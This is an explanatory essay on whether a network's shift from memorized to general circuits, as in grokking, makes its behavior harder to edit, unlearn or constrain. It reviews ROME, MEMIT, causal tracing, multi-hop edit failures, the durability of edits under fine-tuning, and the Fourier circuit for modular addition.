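# Does a shift from memorized to general circuits make model behavior harder to edit?

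## Memorized behavior, computed behavior and what it means to edit them

Two neural networks can give the same answers but reach them in different ways. For example, two small models might be trained to add two numbers. One stores each sum from its training data separately, such as "7 + 5 = 12", and can only guess at other sums. The other has learned to add, so it gets 12 from 7 and 5 by the same steps that give 13 for 8 and 5, whether or not either sum appeared in training. Both models give the same answers on the training examples. A network sometimes shifts from storing answers to computing them during training, and it is an open question whether this shift makes its behavior harder to change afterwards.

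Whether the storing model or the adding model is harder to edit depends on the edit. Suppose someone wants the model to answer 7 + 5 with 13. On a simple picture of storage, the storing model has an entry for this sum that can be overwritten. The adding model has no such entry, and altering its adding steps would change other sums too, so the edit probably has to add a piece that detects this pair of numbers and overrides the usual result. Now suppose someone wants the model to add as on a clock face, so that 7 + 8 gives 3. The storing model needs a new entry for every sum that passes twelve, while altering one step might be enough in the adding model.

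### Weights, layers and training

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, arranged in stages called *layers*. Its *weights* are the adjustable numbers used in those operations, and they contain everything the network has learned. A small research model has a few hundred thousand weights, and a large language model has billions.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a list of numbers. *Attention* moves information between tokens. To complete "7 + 5 =", the model has to bring the 7 and the 5 together at the equals sign. *MLP blocks* (multi-layer perceptrons) process each token's position separately, multiplying its numbers by a matrix of weights, applying a simple non-linear function and multiplying by another matrix. Attention and MLP blocks both add their output to a running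 total called the residual stream, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares to a shared memory. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that any component can influence any later component because each contribution is added to the stream. Editing one matrix in an early layer therefore changes the input to every later layer.

Training sets the weights by *gradient descent*. A formula, the loss, scores how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. The training program works out for each weight which direction would lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Many training runs also use *weight decay*, a penalty on the size of the weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training then minimizes as

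prediction error + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and α sets how heavily the penalty counts. The network comes under pressure to get its answers right with small weights.

*Fine-tuning* is further training after pretraining, the long initial training that gives a model its general abilities. It usually uses a much smaller and more specific dataset, and it can adjust every weight. LoRA, a variant that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices beside them. These matrices are "low-rank", meaning that a few numbers per row and column describe them completely.

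### Circuits and grokking

A *circuit* is the part of a network's internal computation that produces a given behavior. The usage goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that people could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a later, more formal definition. It treats the whole network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph whose parts jointly produce the behavior. Researchers differ over what to take as nodes. Some use whole attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) and MLP blocks, while others use single neurons or *features*, which are patterns of activity that stand for something recognizable.

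A *memorizing circuit* stores the answer to each training case separately, while a *general circuit* computes answers by a procedure that also works on cases outside the training data. Varma and colleagues compare the two by *circuit efficiency*, which is how strongly a circuit can favor its answers with weights of a given size.

Model behavior often mixes memorization and computation. In a 2025 study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another finds the last digit using what amounts to a memorized table of one-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they yield 95. The table entry for 6 and 9 is a stored fact, but the model uses it for every sum whose terms end in those digits. The entry is also active when the model predicts times in a table of astronomical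 measurements or the year of a journal volume in a citation. Whether it counts as memorized or general depends on which cases one considers, and editing it would affect all of them.

The clearest examples of a shift from memorized to general circuits come from very small networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on tables of arithmetic operations. Their best-known example used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97, and trained the network on half of the equations. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no hint of its size. The network got almost all of its training equations right within 1,000 steps of gradient descent, but it showed very little success on the other half until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step one million. Power and colleagues used the name *grokking* for this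 jump in accuracy on unseen cases long after the network has fitted its training cases. They ran that example without weight decay to show how late the jump can come. When they compared training methods on another task, weight decay helped most, and more than halved the amount of data the network needed relative to most of the alternatives. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorized, even with 95 percent of the table in its training set.

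Researchers have since worked out that a network of this type adds by using positions on circles, but they disagree on why the jump happens. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) describe three phases: memorization, a plateau with no visible change, and generalization. They review about ten proposed explanations, including a drift toward smaller weights, a drift toward simpler solutions, competition between a memorizing and a generalizing sub-network, and rounding errors that stall training. They conclude that no single mechanism accounts for the evidence and that several may act at different stages. Researchers also disagree about the role of weight decay, with the survey's tables listing three works that find it necessary for the jump and eight that do not. Much of the evidence comes from toy problems, especially modular addition, although researchers have also seen grokking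 on images, film reviews and molecules.

Large language models don't seem to grok all at once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports "local" grokking, in which the model groks different parts of the training data at different times. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for delayed generalization in a single ability, grammar. So in a large model, "before or after grokking" can describe a particular behavior but not the model as a whole.

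### Three kinds of change and four measures

*Model editing* is a targeted change to a trained model's weights, meant to alter one fact or behavior. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as altering the weights "minimally and precisely", so that the targeted information and whatever properly depends on it change and the rest stays the same. Editors such as ROME, a widely used method, calculate a small correction to weights in a place where the fact appears to be stored.

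*Unlearning* removes the influence of chosen training data, the *forget set*, while keeping that of the remaining data, the *retain set*. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, give the standard ideal, which is that the model should behave as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch achieves this but takes too much compute, so most methods approximate it, for example by running gradient descent in reverse on the forget set. A network with a general circuit for addition would still answer 12 to 7 + 5 if it had never seen that equation. Removing the equation's influence is therefore different from removing the network's ability to answer it, whereas for a memorizing circuit the two are nearly the same.

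A *fine-tuned constraint* is a limit on behavior that developers add by further training, after the model has learned the underlying ability. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for using them together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. During safety fine-tuning, its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests. They meant it to keep its underlying abilities, including its knowledge of chemistry, and only stop using them in some circumstances.

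These categories sort changes by purpose. The tools overlap, and one can edit a fact or unlearn a document by fine-tuning too.

How hard a change is depends on what one measures. *Edit success*, which some researchers call "reliability", measures whether the model now gives the wanted answer in the edited case. *Generality* measures whether the edit carries over to other cases it should cover, and *locality* measures whether it leaves everything else unchanged. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses the president of Mexico as its example. After a successful edit, the model answers "Who is the president of Mexico?" with Claudia Sheinbaum. If the edit has generality, the model gives the same answer to "Who currently leads Mexico?", and if it has locality, the model's answers to unrelated questions don't change.

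*Durability* is whether a change survives further training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) measures it with the edit flip ratio, which is the share of successful edits that stop working after the model is fine-tuned on something else. If 90 edits worked and 18 of them fail after fine-tuning, the ratio is 20 percent. The ratio excludes edits that never worked, so it measures durability separately from edit success.

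The same four measures apply to all three kinds of change, with some translation.

| Measure | Model editing | Unlearning | Fine-tuned constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | The edited question gets the new answer | The model treats the forget set as data it never saw | The model keeps to the limit on the cases used in training |
| Generality | Rewordings and dependent facts follow | Rewordings of the forgotten material are gone too | The limit holds on new cases of the same sort |
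| Locality | Other answers stay the same | Accuracy on the retain set and on new data holds up | Permitted requests get the same help as before |
| Durability | The new answer survives later training | Later training does not bring the material back | The limit survives later training |

An edit can do well on one measure and badly on another. If a model gives the new president's name in response to one exact question but the old name in response to every rewording, the edit has perfect edit success and no generality.

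### Exceptions and rule changes

Making 7 + 5 come out as 13 is an *exception*, a change that makes one case, or a narrow set of cases, depart from a rule the model computes. Switching to clock arithmetic is a *rule change*, which alters the procedure itself and is meant to affect every case it handles. This distinction determines how to score spillover. If an edit to 7 + 5 also shifts 8 + 5, the same change to the same network's weights is a failure of locality for someone who wanted an exception and the beginnings of generality for someone who wanted a new rule.

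Most work on editing has dealt with single facts. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats rules as a separate problem because a language model can express one rule in several forms. One of its test cases replaces the formula for the geometric mean of two numbers, √(a × b), with √(a + b). After the edit, the model should write the new formula, describe it in words ("the square root of the sum") and apply it, so that 16 and 9 give 5. If the model writes the new formula but still calculates with the old one, the edit has not changed the rule.

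*Reforming the Mechanism* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines three requirements for editing a model's reasoning. It describes a reasoning pattern as a logical template with placeholders, such as "A implies B, B implies C, therefore A implies C". Replacing A, B and C with any statements gives an instance of the pattern. Edit success means the model gives the wanted verdict on the instances in the editing data. Generality means it does so for every possible substitution, whether the statements are about medicine or mathematics. Locality means the model still correctly judges every premise and conclusion it judged correctly before the edit.

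Facts about the world often fall between an exception and a rule. For example, Nishi and colleagues note that an edit changing who X's parent is should also change who the parent of X's siblings is. They also ask what should follow from an edit that gives Michael Jordan's 1998 most-valuable-player award to Reggie Miller, such as whether the model should now place Miller on the Chicago Bulls. There is no settled answer, so there is no settled way to measure the generality or locality of such an edit.

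### Two opposed expectations

One argument for expecting general circuits to make selective change harder is that they serve many cases with the same weights, so a change aimed at one case tends to reach the others. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, describe such sharing in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons in one MLP block do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's plain-language account of the work, attributes this sharing to training, which rewards a network for reusing its limited number of weights on related tasks. Anyone who wanted to change only how the model counts months could not simply alter those neurons. Lei and colleagues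 state the general intuition that editing one reasoning pattern should disturb another if the two share much of their circuitry, and that the edit should stay contained if they share little.

The opposite prediction is that general circuits are easier to edit. A network that has memorized thousands of equations may spread them all over the same weights, so that overwriting one damages others. In one explanation of grokking that Bertolotti and Cazzola review, a dense sub-network memorizes and a sparse one takes over when the network generalizes. A sparse circuit should be easier to find and to change without affecting anything else. Liang and Li reason similarly that models with better-organized internal representations should unlearn more selectively. But they also note that a network that has grokked has gone over its training data many more times than when it had merely fitted them, and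 that this repetition might entrench the data more deeply.

The two predictions concern different kinds of overlap. The argument from shared machinery is about cases that one rule covers, such as 7 + 5 and 8 + 5, or months and weekdays. The argument from better organization is mostly about material that doesn't need to be stored together, such as the photographs to forget and the photographs to keep. A network could well come to share more machinery within each ability and less between abilities. It would then be harder to make an exception to a rule without side effects, but easier to remove or replace a whole ability.

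## How edits to stored facts work, how far they reach and how long they last

Testing either prediction requires a baseline, because general circuits are harder to edit only if edits to memorized material cause less trouble. The best-studied edits of memorized material change single facts in language models, for example so that a model outputs Paris instead of Seattle as the location of the Space Needle. A model can't work out the city from the name "Space Needle", so it must have stored the connection during training.

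### How ROME rewrites one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". An edit replaces the object and keeps the subject and relation.

The first step is to find where the model recalls the fact, using *causal tracing*. The researchers run the model three times on the same prompt, the first time normally. In the second run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, which makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the model's internal state at one token and one layer to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information about the fact. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with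 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 of those points. At this token, MLP blocks contributed much more than attention (6.6 points at their peak, compared with 1.6 for attention).

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name. They treat the second matrix in such a block, W, as a store of keys and values. For the subject "Space Needle", the *key*, k, is the list of numbers that the first half of the block produces. Multiplying k by W gives the *value*, Wk, which carries information about the Space Needle and is added to the residual stream. The same matrix serves every other subject too, because different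 keys produce different values.

ROME then needs the subject's key and a new value. For the key, k∗, it runs the subject's name through the model after 50 short random texts and averages the results. For the value, v∗, it uses gradient descent to search for a list of numbers that would make the model answer "Paris" if the block produced it. A penalty keeps the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the Space Needle remains the same kind of thing. This search changes no weights. The last step does, by writing the new pair into the matrix:

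Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

Here C records which patterns of numbers are common among keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means. Multiplying the new matrix by k∗ gives exactly v∗, so the Space Needle's key now retrieves Paris. For any other key k, the output shifts by

(v∗ − Wk∗) × (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗

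Another subject gets a tenth of the Space Needle's change if its fraction is 0.1, and no change if its fraction is zero. Dividing out C makes the edit depend less on patterns that many keys share, which keeps the fraction small for most subjects. So ROME can change one case without changing others only if that case has a distinctive key. If a general circuit gave many cases nearly the same key at the edited layer, their fractions would all be close to one and the edit would change every case.

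ROME edits single facts well on the tests its inventors designed. They built a dataset of false facts called CounterFact and made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 100 percent of the edited prompts and 96.4 percent of rewordings. For similar subjects, where the old answer was true and should have stayed, it was more probable than the new one in 75.4 percent of prompts, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Fine-tuning one layer worked equally well on the edited prompts, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4 percent. In one example, ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then generated text saying he invented the first vaccine, and its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change.

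MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, set out its steps. For each new fact, MEMIT finds the state that the residual stream should have at the top of a range of middle layers. It then works upwards from the lowest layer in the range, dividing the remaining gap equally among the layers still to come. It recomputes the keys at each layer, because the changes below have altered them. The update at each layer is

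Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the new keys, R is the gap between the values they should retrieve and the values they retrieve now, and C₀ sets how strongly the update protects older associations. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, report that MEMIT can insert thousands of facts this way. AlphaEdit, as they describe it, adds a stricter safeguard. It confines the weight change to the *null space* of the knowledge it should preserve, meaning the directions in which a change has no effect on the outputs for the older keys.

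CounterFact's locality test uses the same question with other subjects, but edits cause more errors on other questions about the same subject. Ye and colleagues used MEMIT on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, then asked about a different property of each edited subject. In 70 to 75 percent of cases, the edited answer was more probable than the correct one. For example, after an edit naming Steve Jobs as Microsoft's founder, "Steve Jobs" might be more probable than the right answer to some other question about Microsoft. When the question stayed the same and the subject changed, the edited answer was more probable than the correct one in only 18 to 21 percent of cases.

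Word order helps explain the difference. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model computes the key at "Needle", before it has processed the words that specify which fact is needed. The edit therefore takes effect in any sentence that mentions the Space Needle. But some of the spillover comes from how researchers set up the method. MEMIT's usual search for new values takes such large steps that the results lie far outside the model's normal range. When Ye and colleagues used smaller steps in a Llama model, the edits spilled over less than with a more elaborate version of MEMIT designed to prevent this problem. Edits can also distort the learned structure underlying a model's facts, an effect Nishi and colleagues studied in small transformers.

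### Tracing a fact and choosing where to edit it

Meng and colleagues found that tracing effects and edit success both peaked in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They took this as evidence that the model stores facts there. But they had compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J could recall.

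Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit in this model, but ROME edits at layer 6 still succeeded. The correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was slightly negative, at −0.13, and near zero at most other layers. Layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. The researchers then tried tasks where the location of a fact seemed more likely to matter, such as erasing it or strengthening it. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation.

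Their suggested explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They tested short factual prompts on two models, neither larger than GPT-J, so the result may not hold for other kinds of knowledge or for larger models. Still, a ROME edit can succeed without touching the layers where tracing finds the old fact, which counts against the simple picture of an edit overwriting a stored entry. Finding the circuit behind a behavior is therefore not enough to show where to edit it.

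### Why edited facts fail in multi-step questions

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France, but edited models often miss consequences of this kind. Researchers measure this with MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that each combine two to four facts, including edited ones.

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, looked for the cause in how unedited models answer two-step questions, such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the early layers work out the first step. When the model answers correctly, "France" typically becomes detectable at the end of the phrase about the Eiffel Tower around layer 6, and then at the last token of the question, together with the idea of a currency, around layer 13. Later layers use the two to find the answer, which appears around layer 19.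 To test this account, the researchers replaced the representation of the intermediate answer at the last token, for example putting China in place of France. The final answer changed to match in 85 percent of cases.

ROME and MEMIT act in early layers, at the token where the subject's name appears. Suppose an edit changes France's currency to the yen, and the model is then asked which currency is used in the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The question never mentions France, and the model identifies the country only after the edited layers. It then retrieves the currency in later layers, which the edit didn't change, and answers "euro". Methods that edit late layers, such as WISE, have the opposite problem. If the edited fact is needed for the first step, the model uses the old version before it reaches the edited layers. The test results fit this account, since ROME did worse when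 the edited fact came second in the chain and WISE did worse when it came first.

The table gives accuracy in percent on individual steps and on whole questions. Yao and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, and Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on a different version of the benchmark. The two groups developed the editing methods CaKE and MCircKE in response.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, single steps | Llama-3-8B, whole questions | GPT-2 XL, single steps | GPT-2 XL, whole questions |
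|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 79.0 | 27.0 | not reported | not reported |
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 61.5 | 12.5 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 | 46.8 | 8.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 76.7 | 40.5 |
| MCircKE | not tested | not tested | 73.9 | 49.0 |

Even before editing, the Llama model answered far more single steps than whole questions, so editing did not create the whole gap. Yao and colleagues examined cases where an unedited model knew both facts but couldn't combine them. In the worst group, the intermediate answer was detectable at the last token only 18 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent when the model answered correctly. When it did appear there, it tended to be around layer 21, too late for the second step.

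CaKE is an attempt to close the gap with training data. For each new fact, it generates short puzzles that require the model to use the fact at different points in its computation, and fine-tunes the model on them with LoRA. If the new fact is that a certain person is a citizen of Japan, one puzzle describes a book that mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to say which page mentions the person's country. On Llama-3-8B, CaKE's accuracy on whole questions was more than three times ROME's, and scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about one point of the unedited model's.

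MCircKE instead chooses which parts of the model to train. It estimates how much each connection between components contributes to answering a multi-step question, keeps the few thousand most important, and trains low-rank additions only in the components they join. Zhao and colleagues compared this with other choices on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large. Training only the MLP blocks gave 58.9 percent on single facts and 26.0 percent on multi-step questions, training the whole model gave 61.4 and 39.3 percent, and training the selected circuit gave 73.2 and 67.7 percent. A random set of connections of the same size did much worse on both. The researchers concluded that an editor has to change both the storage of a fact and its *routing*, meaning the components that carry it to where the model uses it. However, MCircKE chooses the circuit using the chain of facts in the question, which an editor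 might not have in practice.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the circuits for 200 different cases and found that they overlapped much more than random sets of the same size. This makes it harder to use facts as a baseline for memorized behavior. The link between the Space Needle and Seattle may be particular to that fact, but the model seems to use it through circuitry that many facts share. Making an edit reach further may require changing some of that shared circuitry. Single MCircKE edits shifted scores on two general benchmarks by only 0.10 and 0.24 percent, but Zhao and colleagues leave open whether thousands of edits would interfere with one another. Researchers who edit inference rules, such as Lei and colleagues, change shared circuitry deliberately.

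In these tests, the model must give its final answer immediately. Newer models do much better when they can answer freely. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues edited chat models with the older methods and asked them multi-step questions as an ordinary user would. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with the edited fact. After ROME edits, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 65.8, up from 6.4 before editing. The score was 100 for 57 percent of answers and 0 for 24 percent. In 81 percent of the correct answers, the model worked through the steps in writing.

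Writing out the steps plausibly helps because it splits one hard question into several easy ones. Once the model has written "France", the next lookup can start from that text in the early layers, where the edit is. Much of the failure on multi-step questions therefore comes from requiring the model to do all the steps internally. These failures still matter when models answer without writing out the steps, and even when models could answer freely, about a quarter of the edits had no visible effect.

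### What happens to the old fact

A model that still answers "euro" must have kept the old fact somewhere. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (May 2026), Holmov, Youssef and colleagues tested how much of the original knowledge survives ROME and MEMIT edits. They looked for a *mask*, a fixed set of weights in the edited matrix that would restore the original answers when set to zero. They trained each mask on 3,000 edits covering ten kinds of relation, then tested it on 1,700 edits of other facts from the same ten kinds. If each edit had overwritten its fact in a different way, a single mask should not work on facts outside its training set.

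The researchers trained a separate mask for each combination of editing method and model, using GPT-2 XL, a 3-billion-weight Llama model and a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. The masks removed between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the weights in one edited layer. They made the original answer more probable than the new one again for 82 to 90 percent of the training edits and 68 to 82 percent of the unseen ones. For 60 to 78 percent of the unseen edits, the model's top answer also went back to what it had been before editing. The mask itself could not have supplied those answers, so it is hard to explain their return as mere damage to the edit.

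Holmov and colleagues attribute the result to what they call *overattention*. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edits pushes towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it did towards the original answer before the edit. Attention in later layers passes on this signal, which overwhelms the original fact. The later MLP blocks behave much as they did before. In the Llama model, the signal from the edited layer is weaker, but attention to it rises sharply in layers 19 to 21. In both models, the mask removes the excess attention and leaves the contributions of most MLP blocks roughly unchanged.

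The researchers also applied a mask while ROME was making new edits, and its success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. Most edits evidently depend on the masked weights, but the 38 percent that still worked must have done so some other way. The study covers only ROME and MEMIT, and methods that train the model more broadly may replace facts more completely. For these two methods, it supports Hase and colleagues' suggestion that edits override facts stored elsewhere. It also gives another reason why edits fail to spread, which is that the original fact and its connections to other facts are still in place.

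### Whether edits survive later training

Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well models then retain edited and pretrained facts. They inserted 50 false facts and tracked 100 facts that the model already knew. They then fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated material, after removing any text that shared important words with the facts so that the new training would not directly contradict the edits.

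In Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning on instructions and responses reduced the share of ROME edits that the model retained from 100 percent to 37 percent. It had almost no effect on the pretrained facts. Editing had already reduced those to about 80 percent, and 82 percent remained after fine-tuning.

Edits made by other methods lasted longer. Those made by fine-tuning a single layer survived 63 percent of the time. Those made by MALMEN, which trains a second network to work out the weight changes, survived 82 percent of the time, about the same as the pretrained facts. In GPT-2 XL, MALMEN edits also survived about as often as pretrained facts in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning that Wen and Zhang tried. They survived less often when the new training consisted of short factual statements, the kind that ROME edits survived best. Edits to stored facts can therefore be durable, depending on the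 method and on what the model learns next.

Edited facts survived fine-tuning less well than pretrained ones, even though GPT-2 XL gave ROME's new answers a probability above 99 percent and pretrained answers an average of around 60 percent. The choice of layers to fine-tune mattered more than these probabilities. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the layers above layer 40, far from the edit, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. When they fine-tuned five layers at a time, they damaged an edit most if those layers were centered on the edited one, but the choice of layers made little difference to pretrained facts. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining spreads a fact over many layers because the fact appears in many different wordings in the training data, while an edit puts it in one place.

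If Wen and Zhang are right, an edit that acts at a single point in a general circuit might also wear off under later training, even if the circuit around it is very stable. They didn't test this, as all their edits were to facts.

When edits were lost, the model did not usually return to the original facts. In one case, ROME changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. After two rounds of fine-tuning, the model's top answer was Intel, followed by Nokia. Wen and Zhang take this pattern as a sign that ROME had erased the original knowledge, which conflicts with what Holmov and colleagues found with their masks. The masks are the stronger evidence. Nothing about unrelated fine-tuning should push a model back towards "Microsoft", so the old answer could fail to return even if the model still stored it. Holmov and colleagues searched for a way to bring original answers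 back, and their masks also worked on facts outside the training set.

Many edits to stored facts spread poorly, leave the old fact recoverable or wear off, so an edit to a computed behavior with any of these problems would be no worse. To show that general circuits are harder to edit, an experiment would have to apply the same editing method to memorized and computed versions of the same behavior and get worse results on the computed version.

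## How a network that has grokked modular addition computes its answers

Addition modulo a prime number is the best-understood behavior for such a comparison. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it did so. They didn't try to edit the network, but their account is detailed enough to derive what it would take to add an exception or change the rule.

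The numbers run from 0 to 112 and wrap around at 113, so 100 + 25 gives 12. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons in its MLP block, and roughly 230,000 weights. It takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and outputs a score, or *logit*, for each of the 113 possible answers. Its answer is the number with the highest logit. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon fitted all of these, but took around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach nearly 100 percent accuracy on the other pairs.

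### Adding by turning around a circle

The network places each number on a circle and adds by combining angles, much as moving the hand of a clock adds hours. It uses several circles at once. On each circle, the number a sits at the angle w_k × a, where

w_k = 2πk / 113

The whole number k is the circle's *frequency*, the number of full turns the point makes as you count from 0 to 113. This network used five *key frequencies*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, counting up by one turns the point by 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6 degrees. After 113 steps, the point has made exactly 14 turns and is back at the start, so the network needs no extra mechanism for wrapping around.

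The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding, the first set of weights, converts a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), the coordinates of its point on each circle. It does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block multiply these coordinates together and combine the products, using two identities from school trigonometry. With u for the angle w_k a and v for the angle w_k b, they are:

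   cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

   sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

   Since u + v equals w_k(a + b), the results are the coordinates of the point for a + b.
3. The output weights compare this point with the position of every candidate answer c:

   cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c)

4. The network adds up the comparisons from all the circles, with a weight α_k for each:

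   logit for c ≈ Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, but one circle can't clearly separate the right answer from the others. For 7 + 5 at frequency 14, the answer 12 scores 1 and the answer 20 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a full turn. At frequency 35, the same eight steps end nearly opposite the starting point, so 20 scores −0.990. If all five circles counted equally, 12 would score 5 in total and 20 only about 1.4.

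No part of this circuit is specific to 7 + 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that shared waves can represent the whole addition table without a separate entry for each sum.

### How the researchers checked the account

Nanda and colleagues looked for this structure with Fourier transforms, which break a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five key frequencies, described almost everything that the output weights read from the MLP neurons, leaving a remainder less than 0.55 percent of the size of the whole. Along these directions, the predicted sines and cosines of w_k(a + b) explained 93 to 98 percent of the variation in the neurons' activity. The formula for the logits explained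 95 percent of the variation in the logits.

A formula can fit a network's activity well without describing what produces its answers, so the researchers also used *ablation*, removing components and measuring the effect. The intact network had a loss of 0.00000024 on unseen pairs. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent. Removing the ten directions from the MLP block's output raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using a single frequency, raised the loss by 3 percent and did not change accuracy.

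Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies, but the frequencies differed between networks. Two-layer networks and networks that added modulo 53 or 109 also used this algorithm. Someone editing a similar network could therefore expect to find this kind of circuit, but would have to identify its frequencies each time.

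### Three phases of training

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could trace when the circuit appeared during training. They defined two *progress measures*, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behavior. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key-frequency waves in a + b remain in the logits. It measures how well the general circuit would do without interference. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those waves are removed. It measures how well the network could still answer from memory, assuming that memorized answers are spread over many frequencies and mostly survive the removal.

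| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network's accuracy barely changes, but its answers to the training pairs depend more and more on the general circuit. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorizing components because the general circuit produces the same answers with smaller weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which reproduced the modulo-113 results, attributes the delay to "noise" from the memorized answers drowning out the general circuit until cleanup. Low accuracy on unseen cases is therefore poor evidence that a network only memorizes. Someone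 editing this network at epoch 8,000 would be dealing with both circuits.

An editor can't use these measures to predict when the shift will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

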